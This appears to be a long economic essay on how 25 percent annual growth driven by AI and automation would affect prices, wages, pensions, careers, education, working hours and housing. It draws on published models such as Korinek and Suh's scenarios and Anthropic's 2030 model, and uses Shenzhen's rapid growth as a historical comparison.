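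The haircut takes as long as it ever did, so it still costs an hour's pay. The television now costs an hour and four minutes' pay, which makes the haircut 9.3 times as expensive as before relative to the television. If the central bank had kept the price of televisions at $300, the haircut would cost $279 and the customer would earn $279 an hour. If it had kept wages at $30 an hour, the haircut would still cost $30 and the television would cost $32. The customer can afford the same things in either case.

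Customers whose income didn't keep pace with wages could afford fewer haircuts. Someone whose monthly income always equaled the price of one television could buy ten haircuts a month at the start, but only one at the end.

This example assumes a labor-limited economy. In a fully automated economy, a machine could cut hair, so haircuts would get cheaper along with televisions. Some customers would still want a human hairdresser, and the price would depend on how much hairdressers could earn in other jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages move toward the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

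If computing kept getting cheaper, human work would lose value compared with everything else the economy made. A haircut from a person would then seem cheap to a customer living on dividends, but it would still cost a customer living on wages about an hour's pay.

### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect is named after the economist William Baumol. Harford recalls that Baumol and William Bowen began with the string quartet, which needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time. The musicians' pay, like the hairdresser's, has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts take a growing share of spending unless people go to far fewer of them.

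How fast this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the price of human services relative to goods makes people buy about half a percent fewer services for each unit of goods. Because the price rises by more than the quantity falls, spending on services still rises by about half a percent relative to spending on goods.

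Suppose human services start at 20 percent of spending and never improve, while everything else improves by 25 percent a year. People then spend 0.25 times as much on services as on everything else at the start, and after that:

services spending ÷ other spending = 0.25 × √(relative price of services)

After ten years the relative price of services is 9.3. Its square root is 3.05, which makes the ratio of services spending to all other spending 0.76 and gives services 43 percent of the total. Overall growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending. Services contribute nothing to it, so growth in the tenth year is about 57 percent of 25 percent, or 14 percent.

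| Year | Human services' share of spending | Overall growth rate | Real income compared with today | Income if growth had stayed at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 43 percent | 14 percent | 4.7 times | 9.3 times |
| 20 | 70 percent | 7.5 percent | 12 times | 87 times |
| 30 | 88 percent | 3 percent | 19 times | 808 times |

Nobody gets poorer in this economy. After ten years, people buy more than six times as many goods as at the start. They also buy about twice as many human services, because workers have moved from factories to services. But real income can never exceed 25 times today's level, however cheap goods become, because people would by then spend nearly everything on services that don't improve.

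Overall growth can stay near 25 percent if human services make up very little of spending. But even if they started at 5 percent, they would reach a third of spending after twenty years, and growth would have slowed to about 17 percent. Accelerating progress elsewhere could delay this slowdown but not prevent it. To keep the economy in the table growing at 25 percent, the production of everything else would have to improve by about 70 percent in the tenth year, and by the fifteenth year no amount of progress would be enough. Sustained growth of 25 percent therefore requires machines to take over the human services too, or at least to make the people who provide them much more productive.

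The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, services would stay at 20 percent of spending and growth would stay at 20 percent. At 0.25, services would reach 57 percent of spending after ten years. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates an elasticity between farm products, manufactures and services of about 0.5 across 39 countries and 0.2 to 0.33 among American households. Services in its data include banking and telephone calls as well as haircuts, so these estimates are only a rough guide to the elasticity for human services.

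### What richer people want

People divide their spending differently as their incomes rise, even if relative prices don't change, and the calculation doesn't account for this. A family whose income doubles won't eat twice as much bread, but it may well eat out more than twice as often. Economists call this an income effect, and they call a change in spending caused by relative prices a price effect.

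In Comin and colleagues' model, income effects account for over 73 percent of the predicted shift of workers between sectors within countries. The share is 98 percent for the shift out of farming and smallest for the shift from manufacturing to services. Price effects matter somewhat more in rich countries. The exact split is uncertain, since the economist Timo Boppart, using a different model of demand and American data, found that income and prices contributed about equally.

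In the American household data, a 10 percent rise in total spending goes with a rise of about 12 percent in spending on services, 8 percent on manufactures and 4 percent on farm products. If that pattern held, a tenfold rise in income would roughly double the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactures, even if prices didn't change. With this pattern included, the two-sector calculation would show human services growing even faster as a share of spending, and overall growth slowing sooner.

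Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as people get richer, they will want more services provided by other people. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Phil Trammell replied under the essay that the rich have spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers still get almost none of our spending even though people are now hundreds of times richer, because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy.

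Trammell's objection is strong. A medieval lord who wanted music had to employ musicians, while a far richer person today pays a few dollars a month for recordings. Comin and colleagues show that rising incomes moved people toward services, but most of those services needed human workers at the time, and AI tutoring or medical advice would not. Past spending is therefore a better guide to which needs people will spend money on than to whether a person or a machine will meet them.

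### Are Baumol effects overrated?

When Potlogea and Ho made tasks depend on each other much more strongly in the GATE simulation, growth usually still accelerated a great deal. Skeptics answer that in every earlier productivity boom, the parts of the economy that improved slowly held back overall growth. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. As farming became more productive, it could add less to overall growth. The same has happened with computing. American households now spend about six times as much on haircuts and other personal care as on televisions.

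The same reasoning would have seemed to rule out 3 percent growth in a farming society that grew by 0.1 percent a year. The Baumol effect ties long-run growth to whatever improves slowest among the things people keep paying for, but it doesn't determine how slow that improvement has to be. Farm machinery improved little besides farming, whereas AI and robots could improve most kinds of work, including the work that held growth back before.

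The disagreement is about how quickly machines take over the remaining human work. GATE lets automation spread until it covers every task, while the two-sector calculation assumes people will always provide the same services. Under the assumptions in the table, machines would have to take over a little more than a tenth of the remaining human services each year to hold human services at 20 percent of spending. Over ten years, they would take over two thirds of what people now pay other people to do. A model cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives a similar result, in which growth accelerates without limit despite bottlenecks as long as automation spreads fast enough.

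Two thirds in a decade seems possible for tax advice and tutoring, but much harder for nursing, childcare and restaurant service, which need good robots and customers willing to accept them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests another obstacle, that people may still have to check what machines do. If AI did 99 percent of a job and a person had to inspect the result, the job could go no faster than the inspection. Potlogea and Ho are probably right that Baumol effects wouldn't prevent a few years of very fast growth, but these effects are a much greater threat to growth in the second decade.

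### Buying things that next year's model will outclass

Fast progress in goods would make it harder to decide when to buy them. Suppose a household robot costs $20,000 and next year's equivalent will cost 20 percent less, measured against pay. Buying now costs $4,000 more than waiting, plus a year's interest. If the robot does housework worth $30,000 a year, the family should buy it at once. But if a $30,000 boat falls in price at the same rate and gives the family $2,000 worth of pleasure each summer, waiting a year saves $6,000. The family should keep waiting until the price has fallen below $10,000, which takes five years.

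People would therefore put off buying things they don't use every day, but they would still buy everyday things without much delay, even as prices fell. In the late 1990s the price of a computer of a given quality fell by about a quarter a year, yet the share of American households with a computer rose from 37 percent in 1997 to 51 percent in 2000.

Paying extra for things that last would also make less sense. If new dishwashers offer 25 percent more for the money every year, the service an old one provides loses 20 percent of its value each year, even if the machine works as well as ever. Ten years of service would then be worth only a third more than five, compared with 90 percent more when products improve by 2 percent a year. Manufacturers would have good reason to build cheaper, shorter-lived machines, and many households would rather rent than own something that loses value so quickly.

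People would repair fewer things for the same reason, as long as human workers did the repairs. If fixing a washing machine costs $150 and a new one costs $600, most owners will have it fixed. After a little over six years of 25 percent progress in manufacturing, the repair would cost as much as a new machine. But if robots could do repairs, it could become worthwhile to fix even things that people throw away now.

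Some old products would become useless much faster than others. An old refrigerator would still keep food cold after better ones came out, so its owner would lose little except resale value. An old phone might stop working with new software, and a car without the latest safety system might become expensive to insure. Cars would also improve in steps, because companies have to test and certify a new model before selling it. A buyer might get a bargain on the old model just before the new one arrived, or find that an update had brought most of the improvement to both models.

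### Contracts and pensions

Fixed-price contracts are risky when prices change this fast. Suppose the central bank keeps average inflation at 2 percent in the two-sector economy. In the first year, goods get 2 to 3 percent cheaper and human services about 22 percent more expensive. A cleaning company that agreed to clean an office for $200 a month would need about $510 a month after five years to cover the same hours at the going wage. It would have gone bankrupt or broken the contract long before then. A customer with a five-year contract for internet service would end up overpaying for an outdated connection.

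Firms would respond with shorter contracts or with clauses that adjust the price. The choice of index would matter a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that many union agreements and pension plans tie payments to its consumer price index, which works well when wages and prices move at similar rates. In this economy, a worker whose pay followed that index for three years would earn 40 percent less than the market rate, and would probably have left by then. A borrower with a fixed-rate mortgage would benefit, because wages would rise quickly while the repayments stayed the same.

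Pensioners can't raise their income by changing employers. At $30 an hour, a pension of $2,000 a month would pay for 67 hours of home care. Ten years later, the pension would have risen with the price index to $2,440, but an hour of care would cost $171, so the pension would pay for only 14 hours. It would also buy twice as many goods as before. A healthy pensioner who mainly buys goods would therefore be much better off, while one who needs help getting dressed would be far worse off unless a robot could do it.

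The definition of the price index would start to matter. An index that kept the original shopping basket for those ten years would show the cost of living rising by a third more than one that allowed for people switching to cheaper things. The Bureau's standard index and its version that allows for switching now differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. A statistical office could keep the gap small by updating the basket often, but a pensioner who couldn't switch away from human care might reasonably prefer the old basket.

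Benefits tied to wages would also produce odd results. In the United States, Social Security bases a new retiree's pension on average wages up to about the time the retiree turns 60, and after that raises it only with prices. If wages grew as in the table, someone retiring at 62 ten years from now would get a pension worth more than three times that of a neighbor with a similar career who retired at 62 today. The official US poverty line also rises only with prices, so almost anyone with a full-time job would soon be far above it, even if they couldn't afford a babysitter.

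Linking pensions to wages throughout retirement would close the gap between the neighbors and protect the pensioner who needs care. It would work less well in a fully automated economy, where wages might fall behind output. Linking pensions to GDP per person would serve pensioners better there, if the government could collect enough tax from the owners of the machines to pay for it.

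## Would people still have jobs, and what would they pay?

Average pay depends on how much the economy produces, how many people work, and the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States the labor share is about 60 percent. If it stayed there and the number of workers didn't change, average pay would grow as fast as output.

If workers received a smaller share of national income, their pay would grow more slowly. But in an economy growing by 25 percent a year, that share could fall a long way before average pay started to fall.

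| Years at 25 percent growth | Output | Average pay if the labor share has halved to 30 percent | Labor share at which pay is the same as today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 times today's | 4.7 times today's | 6.4 percent |
| 20 | 87 times | 43 times | 0.7 percent |
| 30 | 808 times | 404 times | 0.07 percent |

People debating AI and wages often ask whether the labor share of income will go to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calls that outcome a knife-edge. It requires either that machines can replace people perfectly in everything, or that capital keeps growing forever without its return falling below what savers demand. A shortage of land or machines that become outdated too quickly to pay for themselves could prevent this. That is a fair point, but pay could fall even if the labor share stays above zero. After ten years at 25 percent growth, a labor share of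 5 percent would mean lower pay than today.

### When output still needs people

Suppose AI and robots can supply everything needed to build a house, including plans, permits, materials and machinery, except for 200 hours of an electrician's time. As everything else gets cheaper, builders want to start more houses. The number of electricians is limited, so builders offer higher pay to get them, and much of what they save on plans and bricks goes to electricians' wages. Pay in other jobs then rises too, as it did for the hairdressers. Machine owners can't keep the gains forever, because others can build more machines and rent them out for less.

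Past automation roughly followed the pattern described in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A firm automates a task only if that raises productivity, so customers pay less for the product and have money left over for other things, many of which people still have to make. The post argues that this is why labor's share of income has stayed steady.

But in every past economy, the supply of labor limited output. In Patel's podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell says that in a sense nobody has fully automated anything yet. About half of what Americans pay for domestically made computers and electronics still goes to workers, if you count the people who make the machines and the people who make the machines that make those. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore very weak evidence about what would happen to wages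 in an economy that doesn't need people.

### What a machine would charge for the job

However much GDP grows, an employer who can get the same work from a machine won't pay a person more than the machine costs, unless the customer wants a person. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs $15,000. If the computer lasts five years and its owner wants a return of 10 percent a year, it has to bring in about $4,500 a year plus the cost of electricity. Since it can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, that is about 50 cents an hour plus electricity. Physical work would also need a robot, which would raise the price, but the same limit on wages would apply.

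Wages wouldn't fall to that level immediately, because machines would be scarce at first. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, while the United States has about 170 million workers. As long as there are fewer machines than jobs they could do, employers will bid up the rent of a machine until it costs nearly as much as the worker it could replace. Patel notes that renting an H100, a common AI chip, costs more now than three years ago, even though better chips have come out.

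Better software has the opposite effect. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of math, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, work that a machine could do for $60,000 this year would cost about $4,600 next year and $350 the year after.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, accepts that machines put a ceiling on wages but doubts that the ceiling has to be low. When a person does a job, the computing power that would have done it can produce something else, and the wage settles at the value of that other product. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with output, and as the stock of computers grows, nearly all income goes to the computers' owners.

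Restrepo even shows that, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce things, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If workers earned less, some of them could set up a region without AI, make what they used to make, and earn more. The argument fails if land and energy are scarce too, because people in the AI-free region would need farmland and fuel, and they would have to outbid companies that wanted the same land for solar panels. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful.

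Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is less hopeful, arguing that pay could fall below the minimum a person needs to stay alive. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, quotes Paul Crowley asking why anyone would employ a person when AI works better, faster and "for less than it costs me to eat". Moving to an AI-free region looks unlikely to protect people from low wages, because thirty years of 25 percent growth would put enormous pressure on land and energy. Low wages need not mean poverty, though. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be much better off because they would live on investment income.

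### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how an economy could get from the first situation to the second. It divides all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain difficulty, and that limit rises each year. As in the GATE simulation, the tasks depend on each other. In the two scenarios that end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), there is a hardest task, and machines eventually become able to do it. In the other two, there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do.

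| Scenario | How fast machines take over | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | grows about 2 percent a year | rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | growth reaches 18 percent a year | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | growth takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
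| Bout of automation | many tasks soon, the rest slowly | depends on how fast people invest | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 18 percent growth rate assumes that once labor is no longer a bottleneck, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Subtracting 10 cents for wear and tear and 4 cents because people would rather consume now than later leaves 36 cents. Households also prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time, which in the model halves the growth rate from 36 to 18 percent. They still have to invest 56 percent of their output.

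With the paper's starting values, pay is 1.4 units of output per worker before automation speeds up and 0.5 after the collapse, a drop of almost two thirds. Pay then stays at 0.5 while output grows by 18 percent a year.

In the model, wages collapse even though some tasks still need people. Machines do 61 percent of tasks at the start. By the time they do 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent can't employ the whole workforce unless there is a huge amount of machinery for those tasks to support. Otherwise, some people end up doing work that machines also do, for no more than a machine would cost. All workers in the model are alike, so competition brings everyone's pay down to that level. The economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. To prevent the collapse, it would need 9 units when machines do 90 percent of tasks, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

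Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With these parameters, wages do best if machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. They can then grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, as fast as output. If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. In the two-sector price calculation, machines had to take over a little more than a tenth of the remaining human services each year. At that pace, wages in Korinek and Suh's model would still rise.

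A government could slow automation to keep wages growing. In the baseline scenario, a government that cared only about wages would leave automation alone for about 14 years and then slow it. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the country would lose almost everything it could have produced. A milder option is to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

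Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If minerals or other fixed resources account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If machines also automate research, new technology makes everything more productive, including workers paid no more than a machine, and wages start rising again at an accelerating rate. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so it is unclear whether wages would recover from a collapse if research were automated but resources were scarce.

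### Anthropic's model of 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, covers only the years to 2030 but models the job market in more detail. It splits American workers into two groups. Knowledge workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) make up 62 percent, and AI can do some of their tasks. AI doesn't directly affect the rest, such as electricians and construction workers.

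| In 2030 | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Pay in knowledge work compared with no AI | 0.4 percent higher | 0.3 percent lower | 11.5 percent lower |
| Pay in other work compared with no AI | 1.1 percent higher | 5.9 percent higher | 33.6 percent higher |
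| Labor share | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Total labor income compared with no AI | 0.6 percent higher | 1.4 percent higher | 0.5 percent higher |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

Growth of 15 percent a year would double output in about five years. The table's 15.4 percent is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to output growing about 16.6 percent each year, which is why Anthropic's web page for the model gives a doubling time of 4.5 years.

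In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of what knowledge workers do today and more than doubles productivity on those tasks. It does 90 percent of that work without a person, and no new tasks appear for people to move to. That last assumption is harsher than the historical record. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017.

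In the most striking result, total labor income barely changes even though GDP is a third higher, because labor's share of GDP falls by a quarter. Income from capital rises by 81 percent. Knowledge workers' combined pay falls by 31 percent, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less. Other workers' combined pay rises by nearly the same dollar amount. Transferring about 9 percent of GDP to knowledge workers would make up their loss and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead.

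Labor still limits output in this economy, but workers as a group gain nothing from several years of rapid growth. Pay can keep up with output only when the economy has time to add capital and people have time to change jobs. The average wage ends up 30 percent higher than without AI in a version of the extreme scenario where investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. It ends up 9 percent lower if capital responds much more slowly.

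Whether knowledge workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, their pay ends up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay ends up slightly higher than without AI, and 24 percent are unemployed. Moving to another kind of work is hard. Of the unemployed knowledge workers in past surveys who found a job, only 19 percent found one outside knowledge work. Among managers and professionals, the figure was 10 percent.

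The model probably understates how much individual people would lose. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, whereas people who lost their jobs in the past typically took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. The model also doesn't include a slump in spending when people lose their jobs. Most importantly, it leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Robots would put the 34 percent gain for other workers most at risk.

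Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public page about the model, lists criticisms from the economists who reviewed it. Some questioned whether the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### How often would people change occupation?

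Over a forty-year career today, output per person a little more than doubles. At 25 percent growth, the same increase would take three and a half years. If occupations changed in step with output, workers would go through as much change in one career as they now would in eleven.

Jobs might not change in step with output, but history suggests the link is fairly close. Farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent between 1900 and 1930, while the country's output grew about two and a half times. In Japan the same fall took only 15 years, from 1955 to 1970, while output roughly quadrupled. An economy growing by 25 percent a year would grow that much in four to six years. *What will be scarce?* mentions that six in ten of the jobs people hold today didn't exist in 1940. American output per person has grown about fivefold since then, which would take a little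 over seven years at 25 percent a year.

Faster change would also force more people to switch occupations in mid-career. Over thirty years, an occupation can halve in size without anyone leaving it early, because older workers retire and young people choose something else. Over five years, only about an eighth of workers reach retirement, so most of those leaving would have to be people of 35 or 50 who already have a trade, a mortgage and perhaps a license that took years to get. If half the jobs in a typical occupation disappeared every five years, the average stay in one would be about seven years, and a worker would have five or six occupations in a lifetime.

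Firms may not be able to reorganize that fast. On Patel's podcast, Imas said that American phone companies took twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their telephone operators, even though the technology already existed. The operators found other work, mostly at lower pay. A delay like that would protect workers but also hold back growth, so the economy couldn't grow 25 percent a year if many occupations took twenty years to automate.

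In a labor-limited economy, the upheaval might eventually ease as more people moved into slow-changing work that machines can't do. A nursery teacher might keep the same job for forty years, even though an engineer who designed robots might need a new occupation twice a decade.

### Is a four-year degree still worth it?

An economy growing by 25 percent a year would be 2.4 times as large at the end of a four-year degree as at the start. Someone who trains for eleven years to become a doctor would start practicing in an economy almost twelve times as large as when their training began.

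Rapid growth doesn't by itself make education a bad investment. Leaving out tuition, a four-year degree costs about four years of pay. If graduates earn 60 percent more than other workers, they earn that back in a little under seven years. This is true at 2 or 25 percent growth if interest rates rise along with wage growth, because the pay a student gives up and the extra pay later grow at the same rate.

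The value of training would depend on how long the skills stayed useful. A degree that is an excellent investment if its skills stay in demand for forty years leaves the student a year's pay worse off if demand ends five years after graduation. A one-year course that raises pay by 30 percent pays for itself in three years and four months, so people would have good reason to take short courses throughout their lives. The first year of a long degree would be especially risky, because the material would be three years out of date before the student earned anything from it.

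The safest subjects to study would be those that change least. Learning to comfort a frightened patient, for example, might stay useful longer than learning to read scans. But if full automation were coming, no course would be a safe investment, and people would study mostly out of curiosity.

### Raises, seniority and long contracts

Most employers change base pay about once a year. If the going wage rises by 25 percent a year, someone whose raise is due next week earns 20 percent less than a new colleague doing the same work. Employers would probably switch to raises of nearly 6 percent every quarter, or lose people each year in the months before the annual raise.

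Seniority pay scales would matter much less. A firm that adds 2 percent to pay for each year of service gives a ten-year veteran about a fifth more than a beginner. In this economy, a beginner's pay would grow by that much in ten months. Firms that wanted to reward loyalty would have to pay long-serving workers a set percentage more than that month's new hires.

Law firms, universities and hospitals give their junior staff low pay now in return for a reward later. That would be hard to sustain, because most people would rather have the money now than bet on such an uncertain future. An associate who hopes to become a partner in eight years, for example, would be betting on a firm in an economy six times as large, where AI might do most of what partners do.

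A three-year pay deal could include annual raises of 25 percent. But if the market wage grew by only 10 percent a year, the employer would be paying 47 percent more than the market wage after the third raise. Both sides would be safer tying pay to the going wage in the same occupation, if somebody published that figure often enough. They would still have to agree on what to do if the occupation disappeared before the contract ended.

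### Would people work less?

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. He worried that mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose" (quoted in O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Americans are now about seven times richer than they were in 1930, in line with his prediction, but a full-time job still takes about forty hours a week.

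Working hours have fallen over the longer run. American workers worked about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, while output per person has grown around fourteenfold. Hours therefore fell by about an eighth for each doubling of income. If that pattern continued at 25 percent growth, today's 40-hour week would shrink to 26 hours after ten years and 17 after twenty, and would reach the 15-hour week Keynes predicted a few years after that.

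Most of the decline in American working hours came before 1940. Since then, income per person has risen about fivefold, while hours have fallen only a little. Germans now work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, partly because more of them work part-time, so rich countries can make different choices about working hours. Unions and laws brought about much of the earlier decline, and both tend to change slowly.

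How much people need to work would also depend on what they want to buy. In a labor-limited economy, a person who mainly wants gadgets and clothes could soon live well on ten hours' work a week, but parents who want forty hours of human childcare a week would have to keep working for it, however rich the country became.

If machines could do everything, wages would give people little reason to work. Someone who received $500,000 a year from investments or the government wouldn't take a job for $5 an hour unless they enjoyed it. In the years before full automation, though, workers who expected their wages to collapse might well put in longer hours than people do today, to earn as much as they could first.

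### Work for people who want a person

Alex Imas expects many people to find jobs in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for having a human provide the service. *What will be scarce?* opens with Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making and cutting staff. The company concluded this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. Making coffee is about as easy to automate as any job in the economy, so the example suggests that customers were paying for something besides coffee. But Starbucks is only one company, and its customers may also have disliked the long waits that come with too few staff.

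Besides baristas and musicians, Imas's relational jobs include teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, fitness trainers and hotel staff. In the United States, these fields already employ nearly 50 million people, or about three in ten workers. Many other jobs could become more relational as machines take over their other tasks. On Patel's podcast, Imas gives the example of a doctor who no longer fills in insurance forms but still tells patients their diagnosis and supports them through it. He claims that the labor share will remain substantial, but not that it will stay at 60 percent. His experiments on exclusivity give some support to the idea that people value human work for its own sake.

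Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive every improvement in machines. Fewer people might insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched the best therapists in the world. The cost of an AI good enough to change customers' minds would then limit a therapist's wage. That limit might be high for childcare and low for tax advice. Imas admits that nobody knows, because economists have hardly measured what customers would pay to keep a person in each role.

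Another worry is that people selling their services would have too few buyers. Patel points out that when people spend part of their income on things machines make, that money leaves the human economy, because machines don't buy services such as haircuts. It comes back only if the machines' owners spend it on human services or the government taxes it and pays it out.

Even so, total pay need not be low. Suppose that after ten years of 25 percent growth, everyone worked in the relational sector and buyers spent 10 percent of the country's output on it. That spending would equal 93 percent of the country's total output today. Since pay now makes up about 60 percent of output, average pay would be about 55 percent higher than it is now. If buyers spent only 5 percent of output on the sector, average pay would be about a fifth lower than now.

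The number of buyers matters because each person has only so many hours to enjoy other people's services. If the richest 1 percent of American households did all the buying, each would need about 125 full-time workers to keep everyone employed. In a family of two or three, each person would have about eighteen people working for them at every waking moment. Some of the work would go into things like handmade furniture, which takes a long time to make but none of the owner's time to receive. But such families seem unlikely to want that many people around, or to pay well when millions of others were looking for the same work.

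If income were spread widely, people could buy services from each other. A nurse could pay for piano lessons, the piano teacher could eat in restaurants, and the waiter could hire a nurse for an elderly parent. The relational sector could then employ most people who wanted a job, although in a fully automated economy they would need some income from the machines before they could start buying from each other.

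## How fast would homes and cities change?

A well-kept house can stand for a century or more, so cities usually change much more slowly than the things inside homes. How fast a city changes depends on how much people build and demolish each year.

If the number of buildings grew by 25 percent a year and none were demolished, there would be 9.3 times as many after ten years, and about 89 percent of them would be less than ten years old. That share would stay the same for as long as the growth continued. If the number of buildings grew by only 1 percent a year, there would be about a tenth more after ten years, while an economy growing by 25 percent a year would be about nine times as large.

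Rich countries are much closer to the slow case. *America's Housing Supply Problem* (Glaeser and Gyourko) reports that the United States had 144 million homes in 2023 and that the number grew by 0.64 percent a year in the 2010s. Homes added in that decade made up about 6 percent of the 2020 total. In 1980 the country already had 60 percent as many homes as it has now, and most of those are still standing.

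Americans built homes faster in the 1950s than they do now. The housing stock grew by 4 percent a year, and by 1960 about 29 percent of homes were less than ten years old. Housing in Phoenix and Miami grew to two and a half times its earlier size in that decade, so about 60 percent of homes there were that new. Even in those cities, the compound growth rate was less than 10 percent a year.

### Shenzhen since 1980

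Shenzhen, on China's border with Hong Kong, is the closest example of a large city growing 20 to 30 percent a year. In 1980 the central government made part of it a special economic zone to attract foreign investment. China Briefing's *Shenzhen GDP Growth Rate Lowest Since 1979* (2013) puts average growth at 27 percent a year from 1980 to 2006. UN-Habitat's *The Story of Shenzhen* (2019) gives about 20 percent for 1980 to 2016, and Dao Insights' *Shenzhen’s yearly GDP growth averages at 20.7% for 4 decades* quotes the mayor giving a similar figure for the forty years to 2019.

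Xinhua reports a 49-fold increase in Shenzhen's output in the 1980s, apparently without correcting for inflation. Growth averaged 31.7 percent a year from 1990 to 1994, according to 上善's *改革開放創造市場機會*, part of a study of the city's entrepreneurs. The long-term averages imply that growth slowed to roughly 10 percent a year after 2006. China Daily's *Shenzhen leads major cities with 5.5% GDP growth on tech edge* (2026) puts it at 5.5 percent from 2020 to 2025.

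| Year | Population | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.33 million | |
| 1990 | 1.7 million | 18 percent |
| 2000 | 7.0 million | 15 percent |
| 2010 | 10.4 million | 4 percent |
| 2019 | 13.4 million | 3 percent |

The 2020 census counted 17.6 million people in Shenzhen, so the later figures in the table are probably too low. Between 1980 and 2006, the city's population grew by about 13 percent a year and its output per person by about 12 percent. More than half of its economic growth therefore came from people moving in, and the whole world couldn't grow at 25 percent a year that way.

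Farmers built most of the newcomers' housing. Wang, Wang and Wu, in *Urbanization and Informal Development in China*, describe how the new city government, which had little money, took the fields for its roads and offices and left the old villages alone. The villagers had lost their crops, so they began renting out rooms. In 1986 the city limited village houses to three storeys, and villagers rushed to build while they still could. In the mid-1990s the city stopped approving village houses at all, and villagers built even more without permission. By the late 1990s most new houses had six to nine storeys and stood so close together that people called them "kiss buildings".

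By 2004 these villages contained 105 million square meters of housing, nearly half of it built after 1999. This implies that their housing stock grew roughly 14 percent a year, about half as fast as the city's economy had been growing. More than half the city's population lived in the villages in 2000, according to *The End of an Era?*, a history of them. Sixth Tone's *Why Urban Villages Are Essential to Shenzhen’s Identity* gives a more recent figure of about 7 million residents.

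Migrants had little choice, because the rules barred them from renting public housing or buying a home on the regular market. They couldn't have afforded one anyway. At the average price in 2001, a 60-square-meter flat cost 378,000 yuan, or 27 years of a typical migrant's 2004 income and 14 years of a typical registered resident's. Wang and colleagues report that prices then rose several-fold within a few years. In the central district of Futian, people in the villages had 11.5 square meters each, less than half the city average.

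Shenzhen's metro also came late. It opened at the end of 2004 with only some 20 kilometers of track, when the city already had about 8 million people. By 2020 it had more than 400 kilometers, an average growth rate of about 20 percent a year.

This was possible partly because money and know-how came from neighboring Hong Kong, where many villagers had relatives, and foreign firms supplied the machinery for the first factories. Brookings (2016) describes the early city as a low-cost, flexible production zone where skills and technology spread much faster than they had in Western economies generations earlier. By 1994, nearly 8,000 export workshops employed a million people. Land was also easy to get, because villages owned their fields collectively and officials expected them to give up the land in return for some compensation.

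Rebuilding Shenzhen proved much harder than building it. When the city redeveloped Gangxia, a village beside its new civic center, the negotiations took a long time and reputedly made 20 people billionaires. An estimated 100,000 residents had to leave, and only villagers with a stake in the property received compensation.

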